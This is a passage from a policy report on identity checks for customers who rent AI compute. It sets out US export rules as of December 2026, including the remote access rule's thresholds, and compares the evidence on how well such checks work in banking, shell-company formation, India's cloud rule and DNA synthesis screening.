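The provider has $14.4 million at stake, so it may be inclined to accept a weak explanation. Egan and Heim propose substantial fines for providers that deliberately ignore the rules, and rewards for employees who reveal the violations.

The investor could matter far more than the amount of compute. 2,000 H100s have a TPP of about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the limit in the remote access rule. If the data centre were in Malaysia and the start-up had a Chinese parent company, the data centre would need a US licence to serve it. Under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same customer could go unnoticed for years. A cluster of 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the remote access rule's limit, would take more than ten years to perform that many operations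 at 40 percent utilisation.

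## What does United States law require in December 2026?

American law does not generally require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty for foreign customers in January 2024 but has not put it into force. The narrower remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires companies that export advanced AI chips, and foreign data centres that use them, to find out whether their customers include companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. If such customers get access to a large amount of compute, the exporter or the data centre needs a licence.

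The table lists the main measures as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who has to check customers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal on foreign cloud customers (January 2024) | Not in force | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers, if the department adopts it |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Never enforced, now rescinded | Nobody |
| Guidance on training for Chinese companies (May 2025) | Guidance only | Chip exporters who see warning signs |
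| Rule on chip sales to China (January 2026) | In force | Chinese buyers of the chips |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | In force, with a transition until February 2027 | Chip exporters and foreign data centres |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House but not the Senate | Depends on later rules |

### The 2024 proposal

The proposal's identity checks came from Trump's order of January 2021, described above, and its reports on large training runs came from Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

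AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed regulation as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account, a company would have had to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. If any were foreign, the company would have had to collect their details and verify them with documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were.

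If a check failed, the company could have given the customer limited access, or watched the account more closely, while it kept trying to verify them. But it would have had to set out in advance when it would refuse or close an account. It would also have had to tell the department once a year how many foreign customers it had not verified and when it planned to cut them off. If it knew that a foreign reseller had not fixed a faulty programme, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

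The duty to report training runs depended on what the cloud company knew. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up and pays part of the investment in credits for its computing infrastructure. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the start-up will use the credits to train a covered model, even though the start-up may never place an ordinary order for chips.

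The department never settled which models the rule covered. The draft mentioned "at least tens of billions of parameters" and left the other technical conditions to later notices. Welch and Fist (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, pointed out that providers would need something they could measure before training began, and suggested using the compute thresholds in Biden's order. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose.

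The department could have fined a company that broke the rule up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $14.4 million order like the hospital start-up's, the maximum fine would have been $28.8 million. A person who broke the rule deliberately could have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order remains in force. It depends on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 and Trump extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The extension notice lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under the emergency and mentions only the revocation of Biden's order.

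The Commerce Department could therefore still adopt the identity checks without the training reports. In 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended adopting the checks first, for other reasons. There is no sign that the department is about to adopt them or that it has formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA listed the proposal as not enacted when it collected the text in March 2025, and none of the later rules on AI chips includes it.

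### Controls on the chips themselves

The government has instead used export rules to try to control who uses AI chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for close allies and small orders. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the parameters of some advanced closed models, so exporting a model could have needed a licence too.

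BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The remote access rule formally rescinded it 18 months later. In the meantime, the Commerce Department drafted another worldwide licensing rule and withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official called the discussions preliminary.

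When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on renting computing power. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for a Chinese company became a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for such training if the model might help military intelligence or weapons programmes.

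The guidance also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough to run up to 8,000 H100s, not counting the power used for cooling, according to figures from Sastry and colleagues. But BIS did not say that renting chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work was illegal, and many data-centre operators concluded that it was allowed.

Under a January 2026 rule, BIS considers each application to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China individually. It had previously tended to refuse these licences. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), contains the KYC condition mentioned earlier, which requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. According to the law firm Pillsbury, exports of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the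 amount shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

The KYC condition makes sense because a Chinese cloud company could buy chips for its own business and then rent them to the military. But the condition leaves the screening to a company that the Chinese government can pressure, in a country where American inspectors have little freedom to investigate. BIS can refuse the next licence if it discovers a problem, but the chips already delivered will stay in China.

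### Twelve million TPP

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. People can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can then change it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS had announced no changes to the rule by 5 December.

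The central provision requires a licence for data centres that give certain companies more than 12 million TPP. It applies anywhere outside the United States and covers companies headquartered in Macau or the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

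The National Law Review (2026) calculated how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the price Cruz quotes, renting 334 B200s would cost about $18 million a year, which is a large expense for a start-up but not for Alibaba. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the TPP of 334 B200s. However, that limit applied to chip shipments, not to computing power provided by a data centre.

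The threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it. A company that rents 700 for three years stays below it, but could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent of the chips' top speed. Few developers would wait three years for one model, but they might train several smaller ones in that time.

The threshold appears to apply to all the covered companies together. For example, a data centre in Norway with no other chips might order 1,000 B200s, planning to rent 200 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company and 150 to a Hungarian carmaker with a Chinese parent. These amount to 7.2 million and 5.4 million TPP. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but the total of 12.6 million does, so the exporter would need a licence. The data centre therefore has to check its smaller customers as well as its largest.

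The operator also cannot avoid the rule by moving some of the chips to another building, because the rule adds up compute across "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that work as a single pooled resource. The link can be digital as well as physical. It is less clear how the rule applies if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and trains one model across both, using the methods of pooled networks. The chips would work together, but both operators might be unaware of it.

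Holland & Knight notes that the intermediaries covered by the rule include companies that supply models to a Chinese company or train models for one. If a German software firm rents the chips, the exporter therefore has to consider whose model the firm is training. That is harder to find out than who owns the firm, and it won't be in a company register.

### What exporters have to find out

The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the licence requirement by refusing to look. The exporter must also obtain the data centre's own ownership checks, as described earlier.

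In the Norwegian example, there are three likely outcomes:

- The data centre shows that Chinese-owned companies will use 350 of the chips. The exporter needs a licence.
- It shows that they will use only 200. The exporter can ship without a licence under this provision and keeps the evidence.
- It refuses to identify its customers' owners, or has never asked. BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping.

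The rule would be much weaker without the presumption in the last case, because an exporter might then prefer a data centre that asked its customers no questions. Under the presumption, a data centre with poor checks can lose its supply of chips even if none of its customers is Chinese. A privacy-minded operator that rents to anyone with a cryptocurrency address would have trouble buying controlled chips from a careful seller.

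Checking formal ownership may not be enough, because BIS also expects exporters to consider control, according to Holland & Knight. The National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The data centre might, for example, have to find out whether a Chinese company still makes the decisions at a business it has formally sold.

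A recipient that starts providing the restricted access after the chips arrive will need permission, and an exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this. BIS treats such a change of use as an in-country transfer, which export law already covers, even if the chips do not move. WilmerHale explains that this makes the data centre's operator liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

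Under a separate provision, exporters have needed a licence since October 2023 to send advanced chips abroad "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this to include chips sent to any data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The 12 million TPP minimum doesn't apply to this test, so it could cover a data centre with 100 H100s if one Chinese customer used 60 of them.

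BIS says the rule has always meant this, so it tells companies that broke it to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks that claim, because BIS had never stated this interpretation and had said in 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on such services. Data centre operators that believed they were following the law may now have to decide whether to report several years of violations.

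### Licences, deadlines and exceptions

Data centres that already provide "significant" compute to the covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres without a licence could face restrictions on future chip exports. BIS will consider applications case by case.

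WilmerHale finds this transition confusing. BIS has not defined "significant", although the word seems to mean the 12 million threshold, and has not said which prohibition the licence would lift. Shipments already on the way when the rule took effect keep the old terms if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December.

The rule makes one exception for *commercial recommender systems*, the software that chooses which products to show a shopper or which videos to show a user. The data-centre provision requires no licence if the covered companies use the compute only for these systems, but the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The system must exclusively rank, filter or suggest content. A Chinese online retailer could use thousands of rented chips to recommend clothes, but would lose the exception if it also ran a chatbot on them.

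A provider will find it hard to confirm that a customer stays within this limit, because it can't usually see what a model does. A recommender system and a text generator may also run on the same kind of hardware, so the provider would probably have to rely on contracts or inspect the customer's software.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of chips reaching prohibited users in these countries unusually high. It can add other countries to the list and may take measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. In July, BIS had approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without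 a licence.

Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian start-up that wants to offer cheap GPUs to local students has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, while Amazon can expand its data centre in Malaysia without that wait. BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also supports the worry described earlier that controls on compute will strengthen the largest providers.

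### What the rule leaves out

The rule is about Chinese and other embargoed companies' access to advanced chips, so it isn't aimed at most people who rent them. No provision requires a data centre to check the passport of a French student who rents one GPU, or of a fraudster who rents chips to adapt an open-weight model, as long as the data centre has good reason to believe that the customer isn't renting for a Chinese company. The rule would help against other kinds of misuse only if data centres decided to check everyone more carefully.

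The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because BIS controls exports and, as the National Law Review explains, the chips in them have not left the country. Under the regulations, an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Norway could therefore rent them in Virginia without one, unless sanctions or another law barred it.

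The 2024 proposal had almost the opposite gap. It covered American cloud companies and data centres in the United States, but not a Norwegian company's data centre in Norway unless it resold American services. If both rules were in force, a large Chinese customer would face a check in either country. With only the remote access rule in force, the American provider has no comparable duty to check whether a customer has a Chinese parent company.

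Heim and Egan's argument for letting Chinese companies rent from American clouds does not fully justify this gap, because their plan depended on providers identifying large customers and reporting suspicious ones. The government can currently cut off a customer in Virginia, but it has no reliable way to learn when it should.

The remote access rule also ended the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model parameters. Supplying a model to a Chinese company can still count towards the 12 million threshold, but only when a foreign data centre provides the compute, so the new provision does not apply to a model that an American company trained in the United States.

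### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its current powers, covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. BIS earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, which is consistent with that wording. WilmerHale doubts that the law supports everything in the new rule.

BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the act would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have designed their compliance systems on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which wants tighter controls, wrote in June that BIS had no authority to require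 a licence for remote access. Supporters of the act would now have to explain why BIS could do much of what the act would allow without it.

BIS has a reasonable argument for new shipments, because the licence applies to the chips and the government has long controlled exports according to what the buyer will do with them. BIS calls the new provision a logical extension of existing controls. The argument is weaker for chips that a data centre installed years ago. Those chips have not moved and may have the same owner, so BIS has to argue that a change of customers amounts to a transfer. A court that rejected this argument could still uphold the rest of the rule.

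The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and its Senate version has sponsors from both parties. As of late November, the Senate had not approved it. If the Senate doesn't approve it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Passing the act would settle most of the doubt about BIS's authority. It could also let BIS close the gap for American data centres, because it would cover access to a chip as well as the chip's movement. But the act alone would not require anyone to verify customers. BIS would have to write rules on which customers need a licence and how a provider should identify them.

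### How sellers and Nvidia responded

Nvidia had begun limiting its customers' Chinese business before the rule appeared. The Financial Times reported that since the summer Nvidia had been telling data-centre operators around the world to get at least 51 percent of their business from customers outside China. The condition applies only to new contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that Nvidia's sales staff seem to have passed it on without any official document. When asked, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

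Accounts differ on whether Nvidia counts revenue, services or chips. Whichever it counts, its condition resembles BIS's test for a data centre's primary user and is much looser than the threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 176 million, almost 15 times the amount that now requires a licence.

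Even this looser limit was a problem for some operators. A Singapore cloud company told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough international customers outside America, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. This year Nvidia has also more than halved the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips. It had reason to be careful, because the incentive for smuggling was strong. In October, a B300 system that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China.

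After 16 November, the companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further than the law. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that sellers told neoclouds, smaller cloud companies specialising in AI, to exclude Chinese firms entirely if they wanted to keep buying chips. The rule allows a data centre to provide Chinese firms with up to 12 million TPP without a licence, provided they are not its main users, and BIS can license more. Sellers also appeared to be looking for other buyers for GPUs they had intended for data centres with Chinese customers.

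A seller that accepts some Chinese customers has to trust the data centre's figures, trace ownership through several countries and keep checking whether the total has passed the threshold. If it makes a mistake, BIS can impose a large penalty. In February, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments to a Chinese company. A ban on all Chinese customers is cheaper to administer, and the seller loses little as long as other buyers want the chips.

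Some of the burden falls on companies that the rule would not have covered. A Chinese start-up that needs eight H100s uses about 1 percent of the threshold, but foreign neoclouds may now refuse its business. Neoclouds have to work out which customers are Chinese, including those that sign up through a foreign subsidiary. To satisfy their suppliers, some may start asking every company who owns it, which would subject small customers to a form of KYC that no law requires.

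## How well do identity checks work where they are already required?

Identity checks in banking help police investigate crimes, but they stop very little criminal money. Many firms skip the checks or carry them out mechanically, though firms comply better where an authority supervises them closely. Nobody seems to have measured what a KYC scheme for AI chips achieves, so the evidence has to come from other businesses that must identify their customers.

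### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account or sign a contract. Most are legal and harmless. But if nobody has recorded who owns one, criminals can use it to hide their identity, and so could a customer whom the law bars from renting chips. International rules require that authorities be able to find the real owner. In practice, authorities depend on the firms that set up companies, which are supposed to ask their customers for identity documents.

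In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for customers check those customers' identities. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email asked the firm to set up a company, and most also asked which documents the customer would have to provide. The researchers counted a firm as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document, such as a passport. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 percent that asked for none.

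About half the emails in the international sample went unanswered, as did more than three-quarters in the American one. To test whether firms were avoiding a suspicious customer, the researchers asked those that hadn't replied whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that harmless question too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with caution.

A customer in the international sample had to contact about 12 firms on average, including those that didn't reply, to be offered a company without showing any identification. The average was about 25 in tax havens and about eight in rich countries.

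The researchers assigned the emails at random so they could compare how firms treated different customers. The ordinary customer came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. Firms should have asked this customer more questions but did not. They offered an anonymous company in response to 8.7 percent of the ordinary emails and 8.9 percent of the suspicious ones. They were more careful with a customer who seemed to pose a terrorist financing risk, but still made the offer in response to 5.4 percent of those emails. When a customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent.

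The researchers never bought a company, so some of the firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. A second round in 2020 and 2021 showed no sign of progress, even though governments had tightened their rules considerably since the first. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 10 percent of emails led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7 percent a decade earlier. The small increase is unreliable because the two rounds covered different sets of firms.

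Banks did not do much better at telling risky customers from innocent ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks for accounts. Some companies looked obviously risky and others innocent, but the banks treated them almost alike. The amount of money the customer offered also made little difference, so greed does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that banks simply follow their routines.

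A compute provider could do the same, collecting the right papers from a military front company and from a start-up that makes hospital software, and approving both. Egan and Heim propose comparing the papers with a public register. Findley and colleagues found that the new public registers of company owners did not require proof, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The comparison therefore helps only if someone has checked the register.

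Some places did enforce the rules. In eight of the jurisdictions that received at least 25 emails, including Denmark, Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no firm offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Firms also seem to respond to an authority that can punish them. In the United States, mentioning that the tax authority enforces disclosure cut the share of emails that led to an anonymous offer from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Elsewhere, a warning about penalties from the international standard-setter made no clear difference.

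### How much criminal money do banks catch?

Anti-money-laundering checks achieve very little by the usual measure, the share of illicit money captured. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a 2011 United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent. The highest estimate Judge and Kashyap found was 1.1 percent, from the European police agency Europol in 2016. A later EU report, quoted by Agence Europe, put seizures at between 2.2 and 4.4 percent of criminal income in nine markets. Seizures were about €4.1 billion a year, and the percentage varies because estimates of criminal income run from €92 billion to €188 billion.

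Even an accurate seizure rate can mislead, because a very effective system might deter criminals from trying and so seize little, as Judge and Kashyap point out. But if banks deterred many criminals, laundering money should have become harder or more expensive. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) finds no evidence that it has.

Anti-money-laundering checks cost far more than they recover. Pol calculated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that compliance costs exceed the recovered money by more than a hundred to one. His rough figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), are $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion, at a cost of more than $300 billion a year. LexisNexis, which sells compliance products, surveyed financial institutions and estimated a similar cost of $274 billion for 2022. Pol warns that the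 data are poorly validated, and the comparison leaves out the rules' other results, such as convicting a human trafficker.

Investigators use the information banks collect. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six law-enforcement agencies, 72 percent of respondents said they had used banks' reports in existing investigations. The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the reports in 94 percent of their cases last year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). A search may turn up nothing useful. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the rules, notes that only 11.7 percent of the tax authority's investigations began with a bank's report of suspicious activity. So the reports more often help with an existing investigation than start a new one. Investigators would probably use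 records of who rented chips in much the same way.

Police receive more reports from financial institutions than they can read. American institutions filed 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, up from about 60,000 in 1996. They must also report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold that has not been adjusted for inflation in more than 50 years. The Government Accountability Office counted roughly 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law-enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of them through the main government portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

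Like the compute providers discussed earlier, banks have an incentive to report doubtful cases, but a compute scheme limited to very large customers would produce far fewer reports than banks do.

Large fines have not made banks reliable either. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, it had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) observes that the bank's compliance programme had nevertheless looked adequate on paper. Regulators have fined virtually every large American and western European bank for such failures. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), summarising an article by Nazzari and Reuter, adds that the fines do not seem to hurt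 the banks' share prices. Banks, like cloud companies, can also earn a lot from customers they ought to refuse.

In April 2026 the US Treasury proposed to relax the banking rules. Banks would get more freedom to decide which customers deserve attention, and regulators would act only on serious or systemic failures. If American officials think thorough paperwork has worked badly for banks, they have little reason to require it for compute.

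The records also need protection. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 leaked documents from the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general has since found that the bureau did not meet several data-protection requirements. Critics of the 2024 cloud proposal worried about this kind of leak.

### Customers whom banks turn away

A bank that fears a fine can also protect itself by refusing any customer who looks complicated, a practice regulators call de-risking. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2025), found that anti-money-laundering duties were behind about half of the company account closures by banks. According to the regulatory news service Vixio, the most common reasons for refusing a customer included incomplete checks and uncertainty about where the money came from, neither of which means that the customer had done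 anything wrong.

Finnish banks refused only 0.8 percent of account applications from private individuals in 2024. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, thinks this is probably because the law obliges banks to offer individuals basic banking services. Companies have no such protection, and cloud customers generally don't either. A KYC rule for compute could therefore lead to a much higher refusal rate, unless it also gave legitimate customers some right to service.

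Charities that work in dangerous places have had particular trouble with banks. In a survey of Muslim-led charities, 68 percent of respondents had difficulty opening a bank account and 42 percent had lost banking services completely, according to Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*. Charities with problems may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. One aid worker described local suppliers coming to field offices and demanding payment at gunpoint after banks delayed transfers.

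Banks may also cut ties with an entire poor country because checking customers there costs more than the business is worth. The size of this effect is uncertain. RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* says that no consistent figures directly show how international pressure over money laundering affects people's access to banks.

### India's rule for rented servers

The Indian government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has had an identity rule for cloud companies and data centres since 2022. The rule also covers providers of virtual private servers, which are rented shares of a physical machine, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address by passing traffic through another computer.

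CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) list what these companies have to record:

- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers;
- who owns the customer;
- why the customer is hiring the service, and for how long;
- the internet addresses the customer uses;
- the email address, internet address and time of registration.

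The company must keep all this for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rule has no minimum size, so it applies to a student who rents one GPU from an Indian cloud as well as to a large developer. The directions mention ownership and purpose, two of the most useful facts in Egan and Heim's proposal. But they require validation only for names and contact details, so a provider could comply by writing down whatever a customer says about its owners.

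The rule was supposed to take effect in late June 2022, but CERT-In postponed the duty to validate names and contact details until 25 September after companies asked for more time.

VPN companies resisted most strongly. Many promise not to keep records of what their users do, and SFLC.in's *Comments on New CERT-In Direction* points out that they did not ask for most of the required details. ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN removed their servers from India in 2022. Some continued to offer Indian internet addresses from machines in other countries, so the requirement did not help Indian investigators and had little effect on these companies' customers.

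A VPN company can leave a country easily because it needs only a few ordinary servers. The owner of a data centre full of AI chips would find it much harder to move. Its customers could still go elsewhere, as critics of the 2024 American proposal feared, but VPN companies' withdrawal from India doesn't show how many would.

No published study appears to have measured whether the rule reduced crime in India. The number of reported cyber incidents can't show whether it did, because the same directions order companies to report incidents within six hours, which alone would raise the count. India's experience shows that a government can impose identity checks on an entire cloud industry, but not yet that doing so is worthwhile.

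### Real names in China, traders in Europe

China goes further. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud and server hosting providers, among other businesses, to ask customers for their real identity and to refuse service to anyone who doesn't provide it. The Cybersecurity Law had already required real names for internet access, phone service and messaging.

Real-name registration makes anonymity harder for ordinary people, including those who criticise the government, but it is less of an obstacle to criminals who can use another person's identity. Since 2020 Chinese police have run a national campaign against people who sell their registered phone cards and bank accounts to fraudsters. This market existed after years of real-name registration, which suggests that a verified name often belongs to someone other than the user. A compute provider would face the same problem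 if a customer passed the check and then lent out the account, which is why proposals for compute also call for monitoring.

European Union law requires identity checks by some businesses that partly resemble cloud providers. Under the Digital Services Act, online marketplaces must collect the names, contact details and identification of traders who sell to consumers, and make an effort to check them. The NIS2 Directive requires member states to make companies that register internet domain names verify their customers' details. Neither law requires a cloud company to verify who rents its chips. On a marketplace for GPUs, the Digital Services Act could lead to checks on the business that offers the chips rather than the person who uses them.

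### Ordering synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also have to decide which customers to trust. A scientist sends a sequence over the internet and receives the DNA by post. Many companies compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In most countries they do this voluntarily.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these precautions and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped orders that screening should have caught. The test covered both sequence and customer screening, so it doesn't show how often the identity check alone failed. But it does show that voluntary safeguards can fail at almost every company tested, even when the industry agrees on the danger.

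A DNA company can't take back material it has shipped, but a compute provider that discovers a customer's lie three weeks into a three-month training run can still end the run.

### Documents that a computer can draw

When a customer signs up online, the provider normally has to rely on a photograph of the passport and perhaps a short video of the customer's face, and software compares the two. Image generators have made both easier to fake. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported in November 2025 that deepfakes (AI-generated or altered images of a person) accounted for one in five fraud attempts against face checks.

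Entrust benefits when businesses worry about fraud, and its figure covers only detected attempts, so it doesn't measure how many fakes succeeded. The trend is still clear enough, and it makes the shell-company experiment look somewhat generous in retrospect. The experiment counted a scanned passport as partial compliance in 2012, but a scan proves much less now.

A stronger method is to have a phone read the chip in a modern passport, which carries a digital signature that an image generator can't imitate. Another is to have a government or bank confirm a person's identity electronically. These methods work against forged pictures but not against a real person who lends out an identity, and they would exclude many of the people described earlier who have no digital ID.

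Forged images matter less when the customer is very large, because the provider can afford to meet the customer's directors, call its bank and visit its office.

### What compute could do better than banks

Compute has a clear advantage because few companies can fill a very large order. A criminal looking for a careless bank has thousands to choose from. If each seller fails to check with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a customer who tries *n* sellers finds a careless one with probability:

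1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the international part of the first shell-company experiment, 8.4 percent of emails led to an offer without identification. At that rate, a customer who could try only five sellers would have a 36 percent chance of success, and one who could try 20 would have an 83 percent chance. Cloud companies would probably examine a multimillion-dollar order more carefully than a small firm answers an email, so the real failure rate should be lower. Even so, a few more careless sellers can quickly undermine the checks made by the others. Checks on small customers are much weaker because someone who needs eight chips can try hundreds of sellers.

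American banks have the advantage of regulators who examine their compliance. Judge and Kashyap find that banks invest more in compliance and seem to comply better than money-transfer companies, which the tax authority supervises only weakly. No American agency routinely examines how cloud companies check their customers. Export officials can investigate a suspected violation or deny a licence, but they do not visit providers every year to read their files. A government that copied the rules for banks without providing examiners would probably get results closer to those of the American firms that sold shell companies.

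A regulator could find out early whether identity checks on compute customers work by using the same method as Findley and colleagues, who estimate that each of their emails took up three to five minutes of a firm's time. It could send compute providers inquiries from invented customers with different owners and compare how many get through. If it did this before the rule took effect and again a year later, it would learn more about whether the checks work than banking regulators learned in decades of counting reports.

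## At what amount of compute should checks begin?

The best threshold depends on whom a government wants to find. Checks aimed at large companies that the law bars from renting could begin at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's AI law, and still exempt almost every student and small firm. But no threshold can separate students from criminals who adapt open-weight models, because both use similar amounts of compute. Governments will also have to revise the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

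### What a high or a low threshold would miss

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a provider would hardly ever have to check anyone. A customer renting B200s at $6.25 an hour each, and running them at 40 percent of their top speed, would have to spend about $190 million to reach the threshold. The hospital start-up described earlier, which wanted 2,000 H100s for 60 days, would use only 4 percent of that compute, so neither it nor a front company for a foreign military that placed the same order would have to be checked.

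With a threshold of 10²² FLOP, the provider would have to check anyone who spent about $19,000 or more, which many university laboratories and small companies can afford. The most expensive bank review mentioned earlier cost $4,500, almost a quarter of that amount. The same review would add about 2 percent to the customer's bill at 10²³ FLOP and about 0.2 percent at 10²⁴. The cost of a check is therefore not a strong objection above 10²³ FLOP, although a customer without the right documents could still lose access.

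Even a threshold of 10²² FLOP is too high to catch most individuals. At the price and speed assumed above, one person with $1,000 can buy about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Covenant AI's thorough fine-tuning of a 72-billion-parameter model took 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

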